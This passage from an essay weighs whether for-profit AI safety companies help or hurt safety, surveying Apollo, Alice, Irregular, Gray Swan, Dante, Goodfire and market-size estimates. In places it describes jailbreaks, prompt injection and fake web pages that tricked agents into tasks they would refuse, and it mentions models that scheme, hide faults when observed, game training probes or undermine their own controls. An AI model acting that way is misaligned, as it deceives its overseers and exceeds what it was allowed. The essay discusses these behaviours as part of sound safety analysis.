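The same commenter had a more basic worry that if businesses hold back from using AI because it is unreliable, a good monitor will lead them to use more of it. Apollo Research makes a similar sales pitch in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), which says that customers face a trade-off between productivity and safety and that the company is building Watcher to resolve it. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors could well make commercial AI more effective, but were quite unlikely to push the frontier forward. He thought faster coding outside the frontier developers would do very little harm. The commenter answered that more useful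 AI also makes developing new models more profitable.

Hobbhahn's reply is convincing for one start-up but harder to apply to the whole industry he predicts. If safety tools become a large market because businesses will not use agents without them, the tools will bring frontier developers a great deal of revenue. They could still be worth having, but the extra money for frontier development would be one of their drawbacks.

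### Getting pulled sideways

Hobbhahn warned about the incentives of safety companies before Apollo had a product. In a 2023 comment on Eric Ho's list of company ideas, he told founders to make "really sure" that their business model matched what improves safety. He imagined a company that sells a product to pay for its research, then keeps moving talented people to the product because it needs the income to survive. He also imagined a testing company that finds only a few customers at the frontier and many wealthy ones elsewhere with weaker models. Each step away from safety would be easy to justify at the time. Turning back later would be hard, because some investors would have come only for the product and some staff would only want to ship it.

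In 2026 he called this getting "pulled sideways" and described three ways it could happen:

- A company sells safety tests to frontier developers, who also ask for tests of capability and for training environments, the practice tasks that make models more capable. These earn more.
- A company builds safety monitors, discovers that they can also measure how capable an agent is, and shifts its effort to that more profitable use.
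- A company builds safety tools for frontier developers, finds that there are too few of them, and turns to ordinary businesses with products that have no clear bearing on AGI.

The third route begins much as Apollo did. Apollo worked with frontier developers first and now sells to other businesses too. Apollo Research (2026) said in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* that it would prioritize companies at the forefront of building or using agents and adapt its tools for a broader market later. By Hobbhahn's standard, selling to other businesses is acceptable as long as the work for them transfers to AGI.

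Hobbhahn admits he worries about his own motivated reasoning. A company might tell itself that selling training environments will help it grow and so increase its safety budget, or that monitoring for failures unrelated to safety will teach it to build better monitors in general. He says both could be true, but that it is very hard to tell when they are. The second rationale is almost the same as his argument for transfer across problems, so the reasoning that justifies starting a company like Apollo could later justify its drift away from safety.

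Writing down in advance what would count as transfer would offer partial protection. Sales figures wouldn't measure it, but Apollo could, for instance, count how many of its findings from customers' agents a frontier developer had adopted, or test whether each new version of Watcher was better at catching a model trying to evade it.

Between 2023 and 2026 Hobbhahn's condition stayed the same, but he became more confident that some companies could meet it. The early failures of real models are a good reason for his confidence, since in 2023 there were few such failures for a monitoring product to catch. But he also now runs a company that depends on his being right. In January he wrote that the demand for safety monitoring and its transfer to AGI had "not yet been verified in practice". Watcher's customers are evidence of demand, but they cannot show that what Apollo learns from them will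 work on AGI.

### Finding any product that sells

Another commenter thought Hobbhahn's test is too strict for a new company. Many successful start-ups change direction at least once, and a founder who insists on a perfect safety product from the start may never find a customer. In the commenter's view, the founder would do better to build whatever sells, then return a year later with more money and a large team to build the product that matters for AGI.

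This is sensible advice about finding customers. But a company that follows it is the kind Hobbhahn warned about in 2023, whose investors and staff joined for the first product and may not want a second. The plan could work for founders who keep control and choose a first product that teaches them something about safety. The second condition is a weaker version of Hobbhahn's own test.

A third commenter thought Hobbhahn had left out one of the best arguments for his position, that some alignment work pays for itself and so gives businesses a reason to fund it. AE Studio also defends this idea, known as a "negative alignment tax". Rinehart (2026), in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, applies similar reasoning to frontier developers and argues that competition to release models has given them strong incentives to build better alignment tools. One of his examples is Petri,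 an AI agent that tests whether another model will deceive, flatter or sabotage in realistic conversations.

But Anthropic built Petri and released it for free, so a safety company may have little to sell here, as with RLHF. Developers also have a commercial incentive to fix the faults they can see, but a scheming model would hide its faults.

### Work that should stay outside companies

Hobbhahn thinks market feedback would actively harm some parts of AI safety, because a company with nothing to sell has to switch to work it can sell. He puts almost all theoretical work in this group, including agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically how goal-directed systems reason and act. He would also keep most AI governance work in nonprofits, or in small teams inside larger organisations that shield them from pressure to make a profit. A consultancy that helps companies or governments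 manage AI better might support itself, but he thinks governance is too hard to turn into a product.

Some technical research could make a little money without growing enough to interest investors. Hobbhahn suggests doing it in a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation.

Researchers often cannot tell at the start whether their work will lead to an AGI safety product. He therefore proposes that funders pay for about six months of exploration before a team chooses its legal form. If the team found such a product, it would start a public benefit corporation and the money would become an investment. Otherwise, it would start a nonprofit and the money would count as a donation. He says that def/acc, 5050, Catalyze Impact and Seldon already come close to this model.

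## The case against relying on for-profit safety companies

Hobbhahn would keep theory and most governance work out of companies, but he wants founders to build the products that meet his test. Sceptics doubt that many companies can meet it, and some think that even a good product could leave the world worse off. They make four claims:

- Customers pay for their own benefit, so a company's priorities move further from public safety than a charity's do.
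- Organisations founded for safety have turned commercial before, so a new one deserves distrust.
- Products that make AI reliable remove a brake on its development.
- Buying safety products makes developers look careful and weakens the push for law.

### Customers and donors

Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people entering AI safety, thinks founders may start a company but should try a nonprofit first. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, Woods writes that being a nonprofit distorts an organisation's incentives "slightly" and being a for-profit distorts them "massively". A charity has to please its donors, but they usually want to improve the world too, so at worst it follows their judgement about how to do that. A company has to please its customers, who usually want something that helps them now. A company can raise more money and move faster, but Woods thinks moving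 fast in the wrong direction is worth nothing, and that people in this field can easily do harm while believing they are helping.

Dave Orr, who has worked with charities' boards and in private companies, replied that charities often achieve nothing because they hear from funders about once a year, while a business hears from customers all the time. Woods answered that customers can tell a company whether its product solves their immediate problem, but not whether AI has become safer. Orr gave the example of a test that detects autonomous behaviour in AI agents. The test is useless if no developer adopts it, so selling it is a large part of making it matter. Woods agreed that profit and impact are more closely linked in some companies than in others, but thought many such tests probably measure nothing relevant to extinction.

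Orr is right that adoption matters, but nonprofits can measure it too. Neuronpedia's free tools reached Google DeepMind and Anthropic without a sale. The argument for nonprofits depends more on whether donors judge risks better than customers do. Donors almost certainly judge the risk of engineered pandemics better, since most customers never think about it, but a customer probably knows more than any donor about the risk of a coding agent deleting files.

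The best reply is that grants also distort research. In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes say researchers chase prestigious conference publications, please grantmakers and build empires. That is a fair criticism of grants. AE Studio's *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) advises founders who cannot tell whether they are making progress on alignment to pick a smaller problem and use customers' opinions as feedback. AE Studio concedes in a footnote that this ties founders to "society's perception of reality", which the sceptics distrust when the risks are severe.

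The profit motive may also affect what a company publishes. A commenter under AE Studio's essay expected large developers to be desperate for alignment expertise within three to five years, so a start-up's most likely route to a payout would be selling itself to one of them. The commenter noted that this discourages a company from publishing everything it discovers. Mawby and Landes answer that secret research is better than research nobody does. That is true if companies bring new people and money into the field, but if they hire researchers who would otherwise have published at a nonprofit, the public loses those findings.

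A reader of *Don't default to nonprofit* suggested that donors could provide a company's initial funding and let the founders keep all the shares. This would remove pressure from investors but not from customers. Woods accepts a company as a last resort, when research is so expensive that only a handful of donors could fund it and those donors have refused.

### The record of safety-minded founders

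A commenter under the BlueDot essay wrote that safety companies have a "very bad track record" and almost inevitably make things worse. The commenter would ask any new founder to demonstrate integrity and explain why their plan will work when earlier ones failed.

The usual examples are OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people worried about AI keep founding these companies and leading investment in them. Most of the $580 million in one early Anthropic round came from rationalists and effective altruists, members of two overlapping movements that took AI risk seriously early on. The company's safety-conscious pitch had convinced them. If Anthropic counts as a failure, investors who cared about safety did not prevent it, which is a reason to doubt that specialised funds can keep companies committed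 to safety.

This record counts against a company that sells monitors only if the same pressures act on it. Frontier developers must raise billions and keep up with rivals, while a monitoring company needs far less money and doesn't have to train a frontier model. One commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a post by a founder of Coordinal Research, first said that every company started by safety-conscious people had been net negative, but later limited the claim to general frontier developers. The commenter thought narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably net positive.

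The author who replied under the BlueDot essay likewise knew of too few failures to call them a pattern. But the sample is also too small to be reassuring, and most of these companies are young. If one safety company in four drifted from its mission within two years, a group of five would still have about a 24 percent chance of showing no drift in that time.

Some distrust is reasonable even if failure isn't inevitable. A commenter under AE Studio's essay had seen several companies fail because of gaps between the founders' goals, a business plan they meant to work out later, and the board's duties to investors. The commenter wanted every purpose-driven company to start as a public benefit corporation. Hobbhahn's worry about getting "pulled sideways" applies even to founders who choose that structure.

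### Removing a brake

Another critic of the BlueDot essay called the difficulties of AI development "an important brake and our lease on life". On this view, AI's mistakes protect people from some of its uses, such as mass surveillance and highly persuasive advertising. The critic also feared that developers would respond to each new alignment technique by racing harder at the same level of risk.

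Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that even completely solving some safety problems could do harm. Company leaders and policymakers can understand "legible" problems and are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves them. Other problems are so obscure that leaders will probably deploy the system anyway. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the rest.

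This argument seems to apply especially to safety companies, because customers pay to fix problems they can see. For example, a monitor that stops agents from deleting databases could end customer complaints and lead developers to give agents more freedom. A model with hidden aims would then get access to more systems before anyone could detect those aims. But Dai also thinks that making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it, and a company whose tests expose scheming would do well by that standard.

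Commenters doubted that leaders stop when problems become visible. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The BlueDot author argued that money, appeals to national security and a bias towards building drive the race, whatever alignment research achieves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the emphasis on rivalry, although a game played by individuals is weak evidence of how companies behave.

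More recent evidence suggests that safety concerns do slow AI companies to some extent. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. But the companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would slow sales to the public while still letting the companies use the models to help build their successors.

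*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two developers would slow down out of self-interest. Each can develop at any speed from zero to full racing. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of racing speed. A disaster that would end both developers' profits is possible only if the leading developer is above the threshold. In an equilibrium, neither developer gains by changing its plan. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

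A product that makes disaster less likely at a given level of capability could therefore tip the firms into racing, as the sceptics fear. But in the model, faster safety progress discourages racing, because firms that keep to the threshold can then advance faster without risk. Two firms that start at the threshold do better if both keep to it than if both race, provided the effective yearly risk from racing is above (1 − *g*) × *m*. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed, and *m* is the rate at which the firms' profits would grow if both raced. If *m* is 10 percent, the risk has to exceed 8 percent when safety moves at a fifth of racing speed, but only 2 percent when it moves at four fifths.

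The firms in this model know the true risk, while Dai's argument is about leaders who don't. A product that fixes only the visible faults would make AI look much safer while reducing the risk only a little, and leaders might race when they would have slowed down had they known the true risk. The brake argument is most convincing for products like that.

One of the AE Studio essay's co-authors argues against holding back, guessing that restraint by safety-minded people slows AI progress by at most 5 percent and roughly halves safety progress. On those numbers, restraint would stretch ten years of AI progress by at most about six months, and giving up half of safety progress for that would be a terrible trade. But the figures are one person's guess, and they count all safety progress as equally useful, which Dai disputes.

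### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means using superficial safety work to appear to care about safety. The Coordinal founder describes hearing that a company that tests models just does developers' work for them and will "safety-wash labs along the way". This would weaken the law only if developers got credit for purchases that change little, and if voters and officials who would otherwise have been willing to push for stricter rules failed to notice.

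There is good evidence from another industry that voluntary action can have this effect. *Does private regulation preempt public regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less likely to seek stricter environmental regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. A pledge by the whole AI industry could therefore affect politics much more than one developer's purchase of a monitor, which would probably have little effect.

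The leading American developers made such a pledge in September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The voluntary one-page agreement asks them to set up four layers of checks, some to be carried out by outside evaluators and independent boards. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

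Some safety companies sell the kind of outside evaluation the accord asks for. The accord could bring them customers while reducing pressure for a law requiring evaluation.

The best reply is Mawby and Landes's point about governments requiring what companies can already buy. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. AE Studio adds that safety companies could build the tools a government needs for strong oversight. The same product could have both effects, so what it does for the buyer matters a great deal. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* similarly argues that the benefits of self-regulation depend on companies making a genuine effort. An audit that can delay a model's release is much less likely to be safety-washing than one that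 only provides material for a press release.

### Harm and wasted effort

Critics often confuse the complaint that a company does harm with the complaint that its founders should have worked on something else. A start-up that stops a shop's chatbot from leaking customer records probably harms nobody. But if its founders could have been securing the weights of frontier models instead, the public may have lost something more valuable.

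One commenter on the Coordinal founder's post thought almost all start-ups were good for the world, except for a small group that were usually betting on very powerful AGI or speeding up AI research. The commenter added that avoiding harm is fairly easy, but building a company that substantially improves safety is a very different problem.

Woods is more pessimistic. She guesses that the most common result of a new nonprofit is no effect, and that the most common result of a new AI company is a slightly higher chance that AI kills everyone. Her guess about companies is credible only if there is a plausible way for their products to raise that risk. A monitor might raise it by making businesses trust agents more, which would bring developers more revenue. Any such effect from the chatbot filter would be tiny.

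Whether the founders wasted their time depends on what else they could have done. Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* argued that much talent was going unused because existing organisations could not grow fast enough to hire it. If so, a new company could employ these people while taking little away from the rest of the field. Hobbhahn had just started Apollo and called the piece "certainly biased". The argument also applies better to junior researchers than to experienced founders, who can now get more philanthropic money.

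### What sceptics would do instead

Philanthropy is an alternative for work that has no customer, but some research is too expensive for most donors, and donors whose fortunes come from AI are not fully independent of the industry.

Public laboratories can study severe risks without finding a buyer, and Britain's AI Security Institute already does. But they need developers to give them access to unreleased models, and they depend on governments whose priorities change. In 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

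Regulation can make every competitor pay for protection, which no safety company can do. But Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Regulators also need working tests and monitors, and may have to buy some from safety companies. For now, the US government has chosen to let the industry regulate itself.

A slowdown would address the brake argument most directly. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

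The main obstacle to slowing AI development is that each developer fears its rivals will keep going. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that face a high risk of disaster and would stop only if their rivals stopped too. If they cannot observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give up. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, and Mills describes models far more powerful than the public ones. International agreement also looks difficult, since Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*The Star*, 2026).

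Even a successful slowdown would leave work for safety companies. AE Studio argues that a pause needs a condition for ending it and active progress towards that condition. Governments would also need to check that developers were complying, and Lucid Computing's proofs of where a model is running could be one way to do so.

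## What safety companies sell and who buys it

A frontier developer may pay an outside company to test whether its next model can break into a computer network. A bank may pay the same company to stop its chatbot from revealing other customers' account balances. Far more businesses have the bank's problem, so work on it will probably attract more money, but the developer's problem is more closely related to severe risk. Most safety companies have to decide how much of each kind of work to do.

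### Red-teaming for frontier developers

Developers hire outsiders to attack their models before release. The attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Developers have their own teams for this, so an outside company has to find attacks that the developer's staff would not have thought of.

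Alice started in 2018 as ActiveFence and spent most of its first decade tracking fraud rings, extremists and coordinated manipulation on consumer platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). It recorded what it found in a dataset called Rabbit Hole, which now supplies attacks for testing AI models. When it raised $140 million in August 2026, Alice (2026) reported that it worked with eight of the ten leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and Cohere, and had nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts.

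That is a lot of revenue for a safety company, but only part of it comes from frontier developers. Alice still protects users of platforms such as TikTok and Amazon, and it sells guardrails to businesses that deploy AI. It says its AI business has grown more than 500 percent in two years but doesn't say how big that business is. If the AI business brought in $5 million in 2024, it would bring in a little over $30 million now, and most of Alice's revenue would still come from its older work.

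Only two of the ten leading frontier developers are not yet Alice customers. To grow, Alice can sell each developer more testing or sell to other businesses. One of its new shareholders, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, already sells to those businesses (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*).

Alice's work on jailbreaks can protect a company's reputation, and it can also reduce severe risk when a jailbreak would give someone useful help with a weapon. But much of the harm Alice tests for is more limited, such as images that can badly hurt the people they depict or target but will not cause a catastrophe. In November 2026, it tried 1,510 hostile prompts on 14 image generators and found half of the results unsafe.

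Irregular's work is closer to severe risk. Before models are released, it gives them hacking tasks and measures how far they get, from bypassing antivirus software to running whole attacks without human help. It also tests how well the models resist attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Developers need the hacking results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and risks) for models including o3 and GPT-5. Anthropic and the British government both use Irregular's scoring framework, SOLVE, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*.

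Irregular (2025) announced $80 million of funding and reported annual revenue in the "millions". Calcalist reported that Sequoia first put in $30 million and that a second round of about $50 million followed a few weeks later. Even if Irregular was earning $9 million a year, it had raised almost nine years' revenue. Sales to frontier developers alone could hardly justify that much funding. Sequoia, which has an investor's interest in praising the company, wrote that Irregular's work today would protect "the enterprises of tomorrow", but conceded that the security market outside large and cloud-based companies was still "nascent".

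Gray Swan already sells to both groups. It runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. Arena has produced over a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train two products. Shade is an agent that automatically attacks a customer's AI system before deployment, and Cygnal monitors the running system and blocks attacks. According to FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier*, the data company Snowflake has built Gray Swan's protection into its AI platform, so businesses can add it to software they already use.

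Madrona, the venture firm that co-led Gray Swan's $40 million Series A, says in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan's product and its work for frontier developers "are the same work". This benefits investors because Gray Swan can sell what it learns from a few developers to thousands of businesses. Hobbhahn's argument for transfer also depends on ordinary customers helping to make frontier models safer. They may do so by paying for bigger competitions, but most of the attacks on frontier models already come from Arena.

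Red-teaming companies usually negotiate a separate contract with each developer because access, secrecy and the number of models vary. A contract to test a finished model can also leave out much of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says such tests could not have caught recent incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a developer uses and monitors a model internally, which outsiders cannot check if they receive only the finished model.

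In November 2026, OpenAI began a trial that gives outside assessors deeper access. Apollo Research's team there will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and controls or those of its successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Few other services in this field bear so directly on loss of control. But Apollo and the other company in the trial, Goodfire, face the competition from nonprofits that Ho warned evaluation companies about in 2023, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names the nonprofits METR and Transluce as assessors.

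### Filters, monitors and records for ordinary companies

A business that buys AI from a frontier developer gets the developer's general safeguards, which are not tailored to its rules. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, may need to discuss drugs that a children's game should never mention. Companies such as Alice and Gray Swan let customers write their own policies. They also check the inputs and outputs of customers' systems, and attack those systems to find gaps. Customers pay for this to avoid leaked data, fines and embarrassment.

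Many buyers do not yet trust these products to block anything. According to CyberMaterial, vendors at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity trade fair, indicated that their customers mostly used AI security tools for monitoring and that none had successfully enforced rules at scale. Their caution is understandable, because wrongly blocking a payment loses money immediately, while wrongly flagging one takes only a minute to review. But monitoring alone will not stop an agent from deleting a database, though the record can help the company work out what happened.

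Apollo's Watcher adds 3 to 5 percent to what a customer spends on coding agents. Because the charge is proportional to use, revenue grows as customers run more agents, without a new sale. But even if Apollo kept the whole charge, its customers would have to spend between $2 billion and $3.3 billion a year on agents for Watcher to match Alice's revenue, and some of the charge presumably pays for the computing that monitoring needs.

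Dante Security helps companies keep track of their AI agents. An agent at work usually uses an employee's login, so if it copies a customer list, existing security software treats this as permitted activity by that employee. Dante first finds the agents running in a company, including unapproved ones. It then traces what each agent was told to do, what it did, and which data it touched, and gives each one a named human owner. *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company is less than a year old and is now getting its first paying customers. NFX, which led its $10 million seed round, has also invested in Alice.

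Security software of this kind usually sells by annual subscription. The potential market is very large, since any business that uses AI agents might want to know who is responsible for them, and insurers or regulators might ask them for that information. But agent developers could add similar records to their own products. A start-up's best protection against this is probably that many customers use agents from several developers and want to see them all in one place.

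A register of the AI agents in an insurance office does little to reduce severe risk, but a finding Dante made while preparing its launch could do more. According to Dina, the company says that fake web pages convinced agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI that they had permission for tasks they would otherwise have refused. An agent with access to a laboratory or a power station might make the same mistake. The finding would be useful to the four developers, although Dante is paid by the businesses that use their agents.

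### Goodfire and the market for interpretability

Goodfire was founded to help developers debug their models. It now also helps train models and searches them for scientific discoveries, so it is a good case for examining whether a safety company's commercial work carries over to safety or pulls the company away from it.

Eric Ho and Dan Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, and Tom McGrath had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team. The three founded Goodfire in June 2024 and raised $7 million two months later in a round led by Lightspeed, with Juniper and Mythos also taking part. The company had hardly any product, so investors were buying a share in a research team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) described it as a public benefit corporation that aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks" by making models more transparent and easier to control.

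Goodfire released its product, Ember, in December 2024. To build it, Goodfire recorded the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it processed text. It then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks this activity into thousands of "features", many of which match recognisable ideas, such as sarcasm or a request for code. A customer could search for a feature and turn it up or down. In one demonstration, Goodfire turned down the features for celebrities, and the model described Brad Pitt as "a human who designs and creates things".

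This control has clear uses in safety. Haize Labs and Apollo were early partners, and Haize Labs turned features up and down to provoke bad behaviour and find weak points. More than 200 researchers used the tools at a hackathon, some of them to detect attacks or to make models forget hazardous knowledge. But the same control can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so its effect depends on who uses it.

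Ember was a tiny business. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, recorded prices of $0.35 per million tokens (word fragments) for a small Llama model and $1.90 for the large one, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer that used the large model at the limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed 2,000 such customers to reach Alice's revenue. It could have raised the limit for large customers, but developers of frontier models were never likely to send their models to an outside service that charged by the token.

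Goodfire found better customers among the makers of specialised scientific models. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms. People cannot read DNA as they read English, so it is hard to tell what such a model has learned. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Evo 2 and found features that matched known biology, including the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, which nobody had labelled for the model.

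A lab has good reason to pay for this because it may find something new in the model and can check whether the model relies on real biology or on an accident of the data. Goodfire has since worked with Prima Mente, whose model led to a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and with Radical AI on materials. Goodfire and Mayo Clinic also produced a free resource on 4.2 million genetic variants, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

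Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in 2025, and Anthropic took part. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. B Capital led the $150 million Series B in February 2026, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion and brought the total from its three announced rounds to $207 million.

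By then Goodfire was selling access to its researchers as much as software. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform that the company uses together with its customers. It also invites a few "design partners" who want custom models. Deals like these can be worth far more than $50,000, but each one takes up the time of scarce researchers. Goodfire will grow faster if its work for one partner produces a tool that the next can use with little help.

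The announcement also said that Goodfire was putting more effort into training. In its method, a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) checks for signs of an unwanted behaviour, and training rewards the model when those signs are absent. Goodfire says this method halved one model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

Using probes in training could be excellent for safety, because ordinary training rewards answers that look right, whereas a probe might reward a model for relying on what it knows. But more reliable models are also more useful, so the method may speed up AI in general, and Hobbhahn's test requires a product to speed up safety more than it speeds up AI overall. A model may also learn to satisfy the probe without becoming honest. Developers would then have made unreliable one of their few tools for detecting when a model is lying.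 They could reduce this risk by keeping some probes out of training and using them only for checks.

Goodfire's descriptions of itself have become less dramatic. It once wrote of "a safe transition into a post-AGI world", and later described its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape "like software". It still called alignment nonnegotiable in its Series B announcement. Companies rewrite their slogans for many reasons, so what Goodfire's staff work on is better evidence of its priorities.

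In February 2026, for example, Goodfire published a way of recording the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model, about 14 times the size of the Llama model it had started with. In June it published research on detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested, which is important if a scheming model would behave better under observation. In September Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit that builds fully open models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to the data used in preference training, the stage that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. That work could help a business whose chatbot flatters its customers, or a frontier developer trying to find out why a model became deceptive.

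The strongest sign of transfer came from OpenAI. After its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, four times its February valuation, and in November named it as one of its embedded assessors. OpenAI evidently thought Goodfire's tools might explain the failure. If it had bought Goodfire, though, OpenAI's rivals might have lost access to those tools.

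So far, Goodfire looks more like a case of transfer than drift. Its Alzheimer's research does almost nothing to reduce severe risk, but it pays for people and methods that a frontier developer wanted when its own models misbehaved. Goodfire's work on training needs closer watching. If its main business became custom models that merely outperform their rivals, it would have followed one of the routes Hobbhahn warns about, even though each step would have looked like interpretability work.

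### Simulated tests for robots

Safeworld sells simulated safety tests to companies that make robots. A simulation can send a child running in front of a robot ten thousand times without endangering anyone, changing the floor, lighting and speed each time. Robot makers have strong reasons to pay for these tests, because they may owe damages when a robot injures someone, and factories and hospitals will want evidence that a robot is safe before they let it in.

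Sales can grow as fast as the robot industry. But large robot makers may build their own simulators, as developers of self-driving cars have done, so an independent company's best customers are probably smaller manufacturers and buyers who want a second opinion. The tests can also miss dangers that the simulation leaves out. If simulated people never trip, for example, a robot may pass every test and still be dangerous on a real staircase.

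Such tests protect people standing near robots, and most of the accidents they prevent would injure a few people at a time. Safeworld's product could also reduce severe risk indirectly if its methods helped others test AI agents in realistic settings before giving them control of dangerous equipment, but that benefit is speculative.

### The business models compared

| Customer | What it buys | How it usually pays | Main limit on sales | Bearing on severe risk |
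|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Red-teaming and evaluations (Alice, Irregular, Gray Swan) | Contracts negotiated one by one | About ten large customers, with their own teams | High for tests of hacking or subversion, lower for offensive content |
| Ordinary companies | Filters and agent monitoring (Gray Swan, Watcher) | Subscription, or a share of spending on agents | Customers' reluctance to let tools block actions | Low directly, higher if developers use the findings |
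| Ordinary companies | Records of who is responsible for an agent (Dante) | Annual subscription | Makers of agents may add the same records | Low |
| Makers of specialised models | Interpretability and help with training (Goodfire) | Custom partnerships, earlier by the token | Scarce researchers | Possibly high, if the methods work on frontier models |
| Robot makers | Simulated safety tests (Safeworld) | By project or subscription | Size of the robot industry, and in-house simulators | Low |

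### How large is the market?

Published estimates of the market's size range from about a billion pounds to hundreds of billions of dollars. They differ partly because they cover different countries and years, but much of the gap comes from counting different products.

In 2024 the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, with combined revenue of about £1 billion. Only 84 specialised in it. The other 440 sold it alongside other services, as an accounting firm might by adding AI audits. If the specialists' share of revenue matched their share of firms, they would have earned about £160 million, or a little under £2 million each. They may have earned much less, because some of the other firms are very large. The £1 billion shows that customers were already paying for AI assurance, but it is little help to a venture fund that wants to back a specialist.

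The count also covers much more than severe risk. For example, AI assurance includes checking whether software for sorting job applications treats women unfairly. This work is worthwhile and its market is growing, but it has almost no connection to risks such as engineered pandemics.

Juniper Ventures gave a far larger figure in a forecast published the same year, putting the world market for "AI assurance technology" at $276 billion by 2030. That is nearly 2,800 times Alice's present revenue. The figure is easier to understand given that it includes IT security that can withstand attacks made with AI, and tools for checking whether a picture or a person is genuine. As attackers adopt AI, almost any cybersecurity product could qualify, and the forecast is close to the $300 billion at which Ralston values the whole cybersecurity industry.

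Spending on security could well be that large in 2030, but much of it would go to established companies that had added AI to existing products, not to new demand for start-ups. Juniper also raises money from outside investors to buy shares in companies in this market, so readers have reason to check how it defines the market before relying on its total.

A newer estimate for Goodfire's market has the same problem. Contrary Research put the market for "explainable AI" at about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030. Explainable AI is an old and broad category that includes software that shows a bank why its model rejected a loan application. The companies Contrary listed that did something closer to Goodfire's work were very young. Tilde had raised $8 million, and Wisent no more than £500,000. Contrary also suggested that Goodfire might sell to drug companies, and cited a market of $8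 billion to $10 billion for drug discovery by 2030. Including that market makes Goodfire's opportunity look bigger, but it doesn't add demand for safety.

Companies' actual sales are a better guide for now, and the figures from 2025 and 2026 are modest. Alice has nearly $100 million a year in sales across all its businesses, Irregular had "millions" in 2025, and Dante is signing its first customers. The market for work on severe risk is smaller still, because it depends mainly on frontier developers. If each of the ten leading developers spent $20 million a year on outside testing, the total would be $200 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent of Juniper's forecast. That could support several companies of Irregular's size, but not many that need to be worth billions.

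## Whether buyers will pay for enough safety

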